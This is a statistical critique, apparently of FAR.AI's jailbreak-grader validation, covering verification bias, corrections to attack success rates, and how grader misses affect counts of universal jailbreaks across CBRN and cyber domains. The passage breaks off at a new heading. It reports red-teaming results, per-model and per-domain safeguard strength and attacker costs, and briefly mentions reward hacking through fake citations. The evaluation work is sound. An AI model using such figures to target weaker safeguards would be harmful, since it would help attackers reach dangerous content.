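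*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automated verifier to sort citations into real and fabricated ones, then had a language model recheck some of the verdicts. The model did not recheck citations that the verifier had labeled real. When the author checked 20 of these by hand, only 12 of the verdicts were correct.

The FDA says that an unbiased estimate requires using the best available standard to recheck at least some of the cases that agreed. FAR.AI already had second labels for 120 responses, most of which were presumably agreed cases, but used them only to calculate kappa. Those labels could also have shown how often labels change when the grader and the first labeler agree. FAR.AI publishes its error tables from before and after its review, so readers can see how much the review changed.

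The review affected the models unequally. The reviewers overturned 8 of 29 supposed misses on Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 3 of 40 on Grok 4.3. This narrowed the gap between the two models' FNRs from seven points (31.5% and 24.5%) to less than two. Much of the similarity between the final rates therefore comes from the review.

### Reporting the rates

These are FAR.AI's final error rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

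| Group | Missed successes | FNR | Wrongly flagged failures | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) | 0 of 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) | 5 of 66 | 7.6% (3.3–16.5) |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) | 0 of 92 | 0.0% (0.0–4.0) |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 | 26.9% (16.8–40.3) | 1 of 85 | 1.2% (0.2–6.4) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 | 22.9% (13.3–36.5) | 2 of 91 | 2.2% (0.6–7.7) |
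| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 85 | 24.7% (16.8–34.8) | 4 of 87 | 4.6% (1.8–11.2) |
| Grok 4.3 | 37 of 161 | 23.0% (17.2–30.1) | 2 of 67 | 3.0% (0.8–10.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 0 | undefined | 2 of 100 | 2.0% (0.6–7.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 0 | undefined | 0 of 100 | 0.0% (0.0–3.7) |
| All | 58 of 246 | 23.6% (18.7–29.3) | 8 of 354 | 2.3% (1.1–4.4) |

The grader did worst in biology, where it missed a third of the successful jailbreaks. Of the 40 biology responses it marked as failures, 20 were successful jailbreaks (calculated). The difference between biology and cyber is probably more than chance, because their intervals barely overlap. The other three domains fall in between, but the sample is too small to rank them.

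The intervals are Wilson score intervals, a standard method for proportions that works reasonably well with small counts. The method assumes that responses are independent, but responses to the same attacker goal or jailbreak technique may succeed or fail for the same reason, in which case the real uncertainty is larger. The proof-checking study allows for this by calculating its intervals from resamples of whole problems, with all their proofs.

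The overall rates also depend on the mix of responses. All 200 responses from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were true failures, and the grader got 198 of them right. Without them, the FPR is 3.9% (6 of 154) instead of 2.3%, and the grader's agreement with the final labels is 84% instead of the published 89%. The FNR doesn't change, because these responses include no true successes.

### Why the 23.6% may not apply to all attempts

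Every real jailbreak in FAR.AI's sample comes from the 400 Gemini and Grok responses. The grader had flagged 194 of these, of which 188 (97%) were real jailbreaks. Of the 206 it had not flagged, 58 (28%) were jailbreaks too. These percentages are sound estimates for flagged and unflagged responses if the sampled responses are typical of their group. But the FNR also depends on the ratio of flagged to unflagged responses in the sample, which FAR.AI chose.

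Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences which patients get the definitive examination. After a scan for cancer, for instance, doctors may be able to take tissue only from the spots the scan highlighted. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that if selection depends only on the test result, the proportions of positive and negative results that are correct stay unbiased, but the sensitivity does not.

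Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. It takes the share of diseased people among the examined patients with each test result and applies it to all patients with that result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a case in which 500 people have a scan:

- Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. This implies about 67 cancers among the 100.
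- Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of these have cancer. This implies 50 cancers among the 400.

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. After the correction, it detects 67 of 117, or 57%.

For a jailbreak grader, let $f$ be the share of all attempts that the grader flags, $p$ the share of flagged responses that are real jailbreaks, and $m$ the share of unflagged responses that are real jailbreaks. Then

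$$\text{FNR}=\frac{(1-f)\,m}{(1-f)\,m+f\,p}$$

FAR.AI's labels give $p=188/194$ and $m=58/206$. The missing number is $f$ for the preliminary runs from which FAR.AI drew the sample. FAR.AI says only that Gemini and Grok had "substantial preliminary attack success". The table shows the FNR for three possible values, calculated on the assumption that the sampled responses are typical of their group:

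| Share of attempts flagged | Successes caught per 1,000 attempts | Successes missed per 1,000 attempts | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 141 | 23% |
| 20% | 194 | 225 | 54% |
| 5% | 48 | 267 | 85% |

The published 23.6% is therefore about right if the grader flagged half of the preliminary attempts, and much too low if it flagged few of them. Sampling error matters much less. If the grader flagged 20% of the attempts, the 95% interval for $m$ gives an FNR between about 48% and 59%.

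The three rows are possible descriptions of the same preliminary runs, so they can't be used to look up the FNR for a weaker or stronger attack. If an attack hardly ever works, most of the unflagged responses will be real refusals, and $m$ will be far below 28%. The bottom row is the least plausible, because it would mean that 32% of the preliminary attempts succeeded while the grader flagged only 5%.

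FAR.AI could remove most of this uncertainty, without labeling more responses, by publishing how many responses each group contained. Each label could then count in proportion to the responses it represents. This correction assumes that the labeled responses were chosen at random within each group, as FAR.AI's were. The proof-checking study records its weights and uses them in its error rates. Without FAR.AI's group sizes, anyone who uses the 23.6% to correct an attack success rate is assuming that the preliminary runs were about as balanced as the sample.

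The same problem affects the comparison between Gemini and Grok, because the grader had flagged 68 of the 172 Gemini responses (40%) and 126 of the 228 Grok responses (55%). Among the unflagged responses, 21 of 104 (20%) were real jailbreaks on Gemini and 37 of 102 (36%) on Grok. If the grader had flagged half of the preliminary attempts on each model, the FNR would be about 18% for Gemini and 27% for Grok (calculated). So the published rates of 24.7% and 23.0% don't establish that the grader misses jailbreaks equally often on the two models.

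The correction also needs a reasonable number of misses. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies after normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard methods are inadequate when there are few false negatives. This is usually the case with a model that resists nearly every attack. Suppose the grader flags 10 of 10,000 attempts on such a model, all correctly, and people label 100 of the unflagged responses. The estimated FNR is 0% if they find no misses and 91% if they find one, because one miss in 100 labels implies about 100 misses among the 9,990 unflagged responses.

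### The 200 responses without a jailbreak

The random sample from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 avoids verification bias, but it contains no jailbreaks according to the final labels. The FNR for each model is therefore undefined (zero divided by zero), and these labels don't show whether the grader would catch all successful attacks on these models or none.

The first labelers marked five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks. The grader had missed all five, so the model's preliminary FNR was 100%, with an interval from 56.6% to 100%. In the second round, reviewers reclassified all five as failed jailbreaks, which left no jailbreaks to calculate the rate from and made it undefined. The reviewers may well have been right, but the result depended on five borderline judgments.

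The grader's 198 correct verdicts out of 200 are weak evidence that it works well, because a grader that marked every response as a failure would have gotten all 200 right. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* makes the same point about its own system, whose verdicts matched the human labels 96% of the time. That match rate wasn't enough to distinguish the system from one that called every citation real.

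If the labels are right, finding no successes in 100 random responses means that the true success rate on each model was probably below about 3% (the 95% upper limit). But FAR.AI's first stage made 60,000 attempts on each model, so a 3% success rate would still mean 1,800 successes per model.

The limit is much weaker for biology, where the grader missed the largest share. The 600 labels include only 20 true failures in biology, so at most 20 of the 200 responses can come from that domain, compared with about 40 if the five domains were evenly represented. The grader flagged 39 or 40 responses in every domain, which suggests that FAR.AI took 80 from each domain for its balanced sample of 400. If so, that sample includes all 80 labeled biology responses, and the 200 include none.

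Testers can find false negatives more efficiently by labeling responses that the grader narrowly rejected. The checker in the proof study reviews each proof eight times and rejects it if any review finds an error, so the study samples proofs that passed seven of the eight reviews as a separate group. A jailbreak tester could do the same with responses that pass two of FAR.AI's three scores and narrowly fail the third. Successful jailbreaks should be more common in this group than among outright refusals, and weighting the groups afterward would keep the estimate valid for all attempts.

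### Who labeled the responses, and from which models

FAR.AI's labelers were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology. For this reason, they judged whether a subject expert could assess the details in a response, and FAR.AI acknowledges that it didn't check whether those details were correct. A confident but wrong procedure could therefore count as a jailbreak. If the grader rejected it, that would be counted as a false negative, and the measured FNR would be too high. A labeler without the background might also fail to notice that a short answer contains the one fact a specialist needs. If the grader also marked that answer as a failure, the false negative would go uncounted. Both labeling errors seem most likely on the technically specific half of the goals, but it isn't possible to tell from the labels which is more common.

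Some studies of harmful scientific content use specialists. For *SciHazard* (2026), three PhD candidates in the relevant field independently labeled each of 173 responses. In *FUSE*, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 responses for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores were closely correlated, but one expert was consistently stricter, and the three averages were 46, 44 and 36. If a response must reach a cutoff score to count as a successful jailbreak, a stricter expert will count fewer successes, and so may also find fewer that the grader missed. *FUSE* treats the experts' agreement with each other as the upper limit on how well an automated grader can agree with them.

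The labeled responses also come mostly from older models. Only the 172 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, fewer than a third of the total, come from a model that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks. A newer model may phrase its partial refusals differently or describe methods that the rubrics don't list, and either could change how often the grader misses a success. The FDA advises developers to evaluate a diagnostic test on the full range of people who will take it. For a leaderboard that adds models as companies release them, the equivalent is to label a sample of responses from each new model.

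## Correcting an attack success rate for grading errors

If testers know how often their grader misses successful attacks and how often it counts failed ones as successes, they can estimate what the attack success rate would have been with perfect grading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a published attack success rate as only an estimate of the rate an ideal assessor would find. The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

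### From the true rate to the measured rate and back

A grader flags a response either because the jailbreak truly succeeded and the grader caught it, or because the jailbreak failed and the grader made a mistake. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $S$ the grader's sensitivity and $F$ its false positive rate. The expected measured rate $r$ is then

$$r = S\,\theta + F\,(1-\theta)$$

FAR.AI's published error rates give $S=76.4\%$ and $F=2.3\%$. If 500 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, this grader should flag about 382 of the successes and 11 of the failures, for a measured rate of 39%. If only 10 of 1,000 succeed, it should flag about 8 successes and 22 failures, for a measured rate of 3%, three times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of $F/(F+1-S)$, which is about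 9% for FAR.AI's grader (calculated). Below that rate, the grader should make a model look more vulnerable than it is, even though it misses about a quarter of successful attacks.

To recover the true rate, subtract $F$ from both sides, which leaves $r-F=(S-F)\,\theta$, and divide:

$$\theta=\frac{r-F}{S-F}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For a measured rate of 40%, it gives

$$\frac{40-2.3}{76.4-2.3}=\frac{37.7}{74.1}\approx 51\%$$

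and for a measured rate of 2% it gives $-0.3/74.1$, or about −0.4%.

The arithmetic is right, even though a true success rate can't be negative. If every attack had failed, a grader with a 2.3% false positive rate would still flag about 23 of 1,000 responses, and here it flagged 20. Chance can easily explain the difference, since the number of false flags would typically vary by about five in either direction. The false positive rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from FAR.AI of 1.1% to 4.4%. Correcting the measured 2% with those two values gives 1.2% and −3.3% (calculated). The grader may also have a lower false positive rate on this model than on those in the validation sample.

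A negative corrected rate is best reported as zero, along with the upper end of an interval. But testers who average corrected rates over several models should keep the negative values, because raising them to zero would push the average up. Corrected rates can also exceed 100%. A measured 80% becomes 105%, which suggests that the grader detects more than 76% of that attack's successes.

### Intervals for the corrected rate

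The error rates come from a limited number of human labels, and their uncertainty has to go into the interval for the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, where $n$ is the number of graded attempts, $m_1$ the number of labeled true successes and $m_0$ the number of labeled true failures:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(S-F)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{S(1-S)}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0}\right]$$

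The first term in the brackets shrinks as the testers grade more attempts, but the other two shrink only as people label more responses. For their 95% interval, Lee and colleagues follow a 2014 method by Lang and Reiczigel, which adjusts each rate slightly for small samples, and they cut off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1.

With FAR.AI's 246 labeled successes and 354 labeled failures, a measured 40% gives these intervals (calculated, treating all responses as independent):

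| Graded attempts | Treating the error rates as exact | Including their uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% to 55% | 46% to 57% |
| 60,000 | 50% to 51% | 47% to 55% |

With 60,000 attempts, as in FAR.AI's first stage, a tester who ignored the uncertainty in the error rates would report an interval about one percentage point wide. Including that uncertainty makes the interval nearly eight points wide. For a measured success rate of 2% in 1,000 attempts, the interval runs from 0 to about 2%, so the slightly negative corrected estimate is compatible with 20 real successes.

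In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with a less accurate judge and 200 labels, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except where the two kinds of error canceled out.

They also calculate how best to divide a fixed number of labels between true successes and true failures. Under their approximation, with FAR.AI's error rates, a tester who measures a rate of 40% would want about twice as many labeled successes as failures. At a measured 2%, the tester would want about 15 failures for every success, because almost all the uncertainty then comes from the false positive rate (calculated). Testers can only approximate this split, since they don't know the true labels until people assign them.

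Some testers estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw many random resamples of their data, repeat the correction on each, and measure how much the result varies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends the bootstrap because one procedure can handle the labels, the graded responses and the pairing of test items between models. But bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when samples are small. In an example with 20 test items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time.

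### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them to measure directly the difference between the attack success rates based on the grader's labels and on human labels. For PPI, the human-labeled attempts must be a random sample of the attempts whose success rate the testers want to know.

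Here is an invented example with 10,200 graded responses from one model:

1. The testers pick 200 responses at random, and people label them.
2. Among the other 10,000, the grader flags 4,000, or 40%.
3. Among the 200, people find 96 successes (48%), while the grader flags 75 responses (37.5%). It caught 73 of the successes and wrongly flagged 2 of the failures. On this sample, then, its rate is 10.5 points too low.
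4. The testers add 10.5 points to the 40% and get 50.5%.

In symbols, with $\bar y$ for the success rate according to people,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=r_{\text{rest}}+(\bar y_{\text{labeled}}-r_{\text{labeled}})$$

The same estimate can be calculated from the human labels. People marked 48% of the labeled sample as successes, but the grader flagged a smaller share of that sample than of the other responses, by 2.5 percentage points, so the sample probably contained slightly too few successes. Adding 2.5 points to 48% gives 50.5% again.

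If the grader is poor, the 2.5 points are mostly noise, and adding all of them could make the estimate worse than using the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies them by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 49.9%. If the grader's verdicts were unrelated to the truth, $\lambda$ would be close to zero, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

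These are the estimates that each method gives for the example, with 95% margins of error (calculated with the standard variance formulas, without small-sample adjustments):

| Method | Estimated success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 40.0% | ±1.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 48.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 51.4% | ±6.3 points |
| PPI | 50.5% | ±4.8 points |
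| PPI++ | 49.9% | ±4.5 points |

The uncorrected rate has by far the smallest margin of error but is about ten percentage points off. Rogan–Gladen has the widest margin of the corrected estimates because it doesn't use the fact that 48% of a random sample succeeded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the labels come from a random sample of the attempts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method using the same yes-or-no verdicts and labels can have a smaller variance than PPI with the best weight.

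### Choosing between the methods

PPI is the better choice when testers can label a random sample of the attempts they are reporting on. It makes no assumption about what causes the grader's errors or whether the grader's error rates are the same on other sets of attempts.

Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels come from a different set of attempts with a different success rate. Suppose a tester measures a 40% success rate on one model and has labels only from another, on which 80% of attacks truly succeed. If the grader has FAR.AI's error rates on both models, it understates the success rate on the labeled model by about 18 points. PPI would add 18 points to the 40% and report 58%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 51% (calculated). Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where they kept the true rate in the test at 50% and varied the rate among the labeled examples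 from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

That advantage depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both places. PPI also needs this assumption if it reuses labels from another model. Fiedler shows that PPI is then unbiased only with a weight of $1/(S-F)$, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

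Another way to use error rates is to build them into a constrained maximum likelihood estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with the judge's true and false positive rates, and has a version for judges whose reliability varies between kinds of output.

### How much labeling a grader saves

Human labels remain the bottleneck even with the best correction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, Dorner and colleagues show that each random label is worth at most

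$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels in a study that used no grader at all, however many responses the grader processes. In the invented example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.59, and the 200 labels do the work of about 470 (calculated).

Their main result is that this factor can't exceed two when the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model is at its task. In a jailbreak test, the model's task is to respond safely, so the limit applies whenever the grader's overall error rate is at least as high as the true attack success rate. For a grader with FAR.AI's error rates, the limit applies to any true success rate below about 3% (calculated).

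The actual saving is usually smaller. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. In the earlier studies they review, PPI rarely added more than 50% to the effective number of labels.

The next table gives the calculated value of one random label, assuming FAR.AI's error rates and an unlimited number of graded responses. A value of 1 means that using the grader does not reduce the number of labels needed.

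| True success rate | With Rogan–Gladen | With PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 labels | 2.4 labels |
| 10% | 1.3 labels | 2.3 labels |
| 1% | 0.2 labels | 1.2 labels |
| 0.1% | 0.02 labels | 1.02 labels |

PPI++ is always worth exactly one label more in these conditions, because it effectively pools the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the success rate among the human labels. At a true rate of 1%, most of the grader's flags are false, and a tester would do better to count the successes in the labeled sample than to use Rogan–Gladen. Labeling more of the flagged responses and weighting the results would help, but Dorner and colleagues found that, for the strongest models, adding PPI to such a design still rarely does better than doubling the labels.

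*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives rules of thumb for using the formula. It recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which multiplies the effective number of human labels by about 1.5, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. FAR.AI's grader would be just below 0.2 at a true success rate of 1% (calculated). The paper also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and its software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15.

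Thirty labels are far too few for a model that is almost never jailbroken, since the grader and the labelers may agree on every one. PPI then treats the grader as perfect. For example, FAR.AI's 100 labeled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 included no successes and no false positives. The paper suggests adding one imaginary false positive and one imaginary false negative to the labeled set, and disclosing them. For Opus 4.7, this would leave the estimate unchanged but give it a margin of error of at least 2.7 percentage points, however many responses the grader processed (calculated).

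### When the correction fails

The correction can be badly wrong if the error rates come from another model. The labeled attempts on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 include no true successes, so correcting the success rate for either model means using the grader's sensitivity on Gemini and Grok. Suppose the grader flags 1% of attempts on one of these models, all correctly. The true success rate is 1.3% if the grader's sensitivity on that model is 76%, but 5% if it is 20%.

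Fiedler documents a failure of this kind with two language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on only one model's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. This correction made the error worse because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

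Borrowing error rates across domains has a similar effect. Correcting a measured 40% with the overall error rates gives 51%, but FAR.AI's rates for biology alone give 60%, and those for chemical weapons give 44% (calculated). The domain rates come from only 60 true successes in biology and 42 in chemical weapons, so neither corrected figure is precise. Error rates measured on plain attacks can also give far too small a correction for a jailbreak that makes the model answer in an unusual style.

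The estimate also fails if testers chose the validation sample by the grader's verdict and didn't reweight it. With the same labels, the reweighted error rates correct a measured 40% to 49% if the grader flagged half of FAR.AI's preliminary attempts on Gemini and Grok, and to 86% if it flagged a fifth of them (calculated). Because the numbers of flagged and unflagged attempts are missing, the 51% in the worked example only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any real attack.

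The correction divides by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, a difference called Youden's J, so it becomes unstable when the two rates are close. The variance of the corrected rate grows with $1/J^2$. FAR.AI's grader has a J of 0.74. In the tests by Davis and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 9B with a yes-or-no question caught 1.5% of true successes and flagged 1.2% of failures, which gives a J of about 0.003. At those error rates, the correction turns a measured success rate of 1% into −89% and one of 2% into 304% (calculated).

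A corrected rate can be misleading even when it falls between 0% and 100%. Fiedler cites 2003 work by Greiner showing that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected rate. Fiedler recommends publishing J with a confidence interval for each model, and making a weaker claim when J is low instead of picking whichever estimator gives the most favorable answer.

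## Counting universal jailbreaks with an imperfect grader

Testers who know their grader's error rates can correct an average success rate. A count of universal jailbreaks is harder to correct, because a variant is counted only if it reaches a pass mark. In the FAR.AI test, the mark is 54 graded successes out of 72 attacker goals in a domain. If the grader misses enough successes, even an excellent jailbreak can fall below that mark.

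### How the pass mark magnifies misses

With the overall error rates that Timm and colleagues measured (23.6% for false negatives and 2.3% for false positives), the expected measured rate reaches 75% only when the true success rate is

$$\theta=\frac{75-2.3}{76.4-2.3}\approx 98\%$$

A variant therefore has to work on about 98% of the goals before it can expect to reach a mark of 75%.

Luck can still carry a weaker variant over the mark or drop a stronger one below it. If $r$ is the expected measured rate and the grader's errors are independent and equally likely on every goal, the chance of at least 54 graded successes is

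$$P=\sum_{k=54}^{72}\binom{72}{k}\,r^k(1-r)^{72-k}$$

For a truly universal jailbreak, this is the variant-level detection probability, the chance that the test counts it as universal. These are the calculated values:

| True success rate | Expected score out of 72 | Chance of reaching 54 | Chance with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0 | 67.1% | 100% |
| 90% | 49.7 | 16.6% | over 99.9% |
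| 80% | 44.3 | 1.2% | 88% |

With a grader that misses 24% of successful responses, the test misses 83% of the variants that work 90% of the time. Changing the pass mark by a single goal can also matter a lot. If the mark were 55, as FAR.AI's looser phrase "more than three quarters" implies, a variant that always works would pass 57% of the time instead of 67%.

The chance of passing falls steeply as the false negative rate rises. For a variant with a true success rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2.3%, the calculation gives:

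| False negative rate | Chance of reaching 54 |
|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 15% | 69% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 23.6% | 17% |
| 30% | 2% |

A grader that missed 10% of successes would lower the count of universal jailbreaks only slightly, but one that missed 30% would miss most of them. FAR.AI's grader is in the range where an error of a few percentage points in the estimated false negative rate greatly changes the result.

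The pass mark has the opposite effect on false positives, making them rare. A variant that truly works on 60% of the goals has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 54. Under these assumptions, almost every variant that FAR.AI counted really works on most of the requests in its domain, and nearly all the errors are variants that should have been counted but weren't.

Testers could lower the pass mark to allow for the grader's misses. A variant with a true success rate of exactly 75% has an expected score of about 42 out of 72, so 42 would be the natural mark. About 98% of variants that work 90% of the time would then pass, along with about 3% of those that work 60% of the time. With FAR.AI's separate error rates for each domain, the equivalent marks would be 36 in biology and 48 in cyber.

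Disease control programs already make this kind of adjustment. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a study of tapeworm infections in people and pigs, calculates how many positive tests a survey may find and still declare a region free of disease. The allowed number depends on the test's error rates, and the study warns that misestimating them leads to a wrong verdict. For example, overestimating the false positive rate sets the limit too high, and an infected region may pass as free. Similarly, a jailbreak tester who overestimated the false negative rate would set the mark for universality too low and count some variants as universal when they aren't.

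### The early screens lose much less

A variant with a true success rate of 90% has an expected measured rate of 69%, well above the 50% that FAR.AI's first two stages require. Such a variant has a 93.4% chance of getting at least 4 of 8 in the first stage and a 98.5% chance of getting at least 12 of 24 in the second. If the stages are independent, together they reject about 8% of these variants. The final threshold then rejects 83% of the rest.

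Most of the universal jailbreaks that the test misses should therefore have reached the final stage and scored in the 40s or low 50s. FAR.AI already has the responses to these jailbreaks. Labeling 72 responses by hand for each variant that narrowly failed would take little work and would show how many belong in the count.

### Biology and cyber

The grader's error rates differ between domains, and the pass mark turns moderate differences into huge ones:

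| Domain | False negative rate | Chance of reaching 54 at a true 100% | Chance at a true 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 33.3% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 41% | 6% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 72% | 19% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 92% | 46% |
| Cyber | 11.4% | over 99.9% | 87% |

(The chances are calculated from each domain's own error rates. Chemical does better than its false negative rate alone would suggest because its false positive rate is 7.6%.)

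A jailbreak that works 90% of the time would almost always count as universal in cyber but almost never in biology. In biology, even a jailbreak that works on every goal has an expected score of 67%, eight points below the 75% threshold, and only about one in twelve such jailbreaks would pass.

These figures depend on a small sample. At the lower end of the 95% interval for biology (22.7%), a variant that always works would have a 73% chance of passing, and one that works 90% of the time would have a 19% chance. At the upper end (45.9%), neither would have a realistic chance of passing.

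Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology, although random search found them on both models in the other four domains. The grader produces the most false negatives in biology, which could partly explain the zeros.

### Evidence that the biology safeguards are real

Several findings suggest that the grader isn't the main explanation. One is how often the developers' systems block biology requests before the model writes anything. Timm and colleagues recorded these blocking rates for the goals without a jailbreak. Each range covers the technically specific goals and the openly harmful ones:

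| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 97–100% | 81–83% |
| Chemical | 0–3% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | 3–8% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% |

A blocked request produces no harmful answer for the grader to miss. Both developers evidently run a filter for biology that they mostly don't apply to other subjects. But the rates are for plain requests, and a jailbreak may get a request past a filter that would otherwise block it.

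Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5, provides better evidence. FAR.AI's expert-composed variants included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on that model, so the grader can recognize them. If the grader missed a third of the successes at random, a count of ten would imply that about 120 of the 500 expert variants worked every time. If those jailbreaks worked only 90% of the time, there would have to be well over 1,000 of them, more than the whole pool. It seems more likely that the grader misses fewer successes when a jailbreak is strong, perhaps because the model then answers fully and without hedging.

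The count of universal jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5. If the newer model had been just as vulnerable, the same method should have found about ten again. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, even allowing for similarities among the ten jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 might phrase its answers in a way that the grader judges less accurately, but a better safeguard is the simpler explanation.

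The differences between domains on Gemini also don't follow the grader's error rates. FAR.AI estimates that a careful attacker would pay $581 for a universal jailbreak in cyber and between $307 and $393 in the three other domains besides biology. If grading errors determined this pattern, cyber should look like the weakest domain, because the grader catches the most successes there.

People who attack models without FAR.AI's grader have also found biology safeguards harder to break. In his December 2025 talk, Davies reported that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, told The Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology and have had longer to refine those safeguards. He also thinks harmful biology requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones than harmful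 chemistry requests are, because so much chemical manufacturing has ordinary uses.

Real safeguards therefore probably explain most of the difference between biology and the other domains. But neither those safeguards nor a test that would count only a small share of universal jailbreaks can show that the true number in biology is zero.

### When the errors are not independent

Real grading errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. If the rubric for one goal lists the wrong content, the grader could miss every correct answer to that goal, whichever variant produced it. Suppose 17 of the 72 goals have this problem and the grader makes no other errors. The grader still misses about 24% of successes overall, but a variant that always works now scores 55 and always passes. To pass, a variant that works 90% of the time has to succeed on at least 54 of the remaining 55 goals, which happens about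 2% of the time.

The errors could also depend on the variant. Some jailbreaks produce answers that are oddly formatted or begin with an apology, and the grader might miss all of these while judging other variants correctly. If 23.6% of variants were affected, the test would miss 23.6% of the universal jailbreaks, and the pass mark would not magnify the grader's error rate.

| True success rate | Errors independent | Same 17 goals always missed | Every success missed for 23.6% of variants |
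|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 100% | 76% |
| 90% | 17% | 2% | 76% |
| 80% | 1% | under 0.1% | 68% |

(The last two columns ignore false positives.)

The same false negative rate is therefore compatible with a detection probability anywhere from 2% to 76% for a variant that works 90% of the time. The truth is probably a mixture. Even weak clustering by variant makes a difference, and epidemiologists have a standard formula for this. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives it as the design effect,

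$$D=1+(b-1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of animals sampled from each herd and $\rho$ is the correlation between animals in the same herd. The variance of a herd's total is $D$ times what it would be if the animals were independent. With 72 responses per variant and a correlation of only 0.1, $D$ is 8.1, and a variant's score typically varies by about 11 goals instead of 4. A variant that works 90% of the time would then reach 54 more than a third of the time, instead of 17% (calculated).

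The ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 limit how many goals the grader can always miss. Each earned at least 54 graded successes on the 72 biology goals, so the grader can't always miss more than 18 of those goals, at least on that model. If it always missed a third of them, the highest possible score would be 48, and no variant could have counted as universal.

FAR.AI could measure the clustering directly by checking whether the misses among its 600 labeled responses concentrate on certain goals or techniques, although 58 misses aren't many to divide up. It would be better to have people label all 72 responses from each of a few strong variants.

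### Near-duplicates inflate the count

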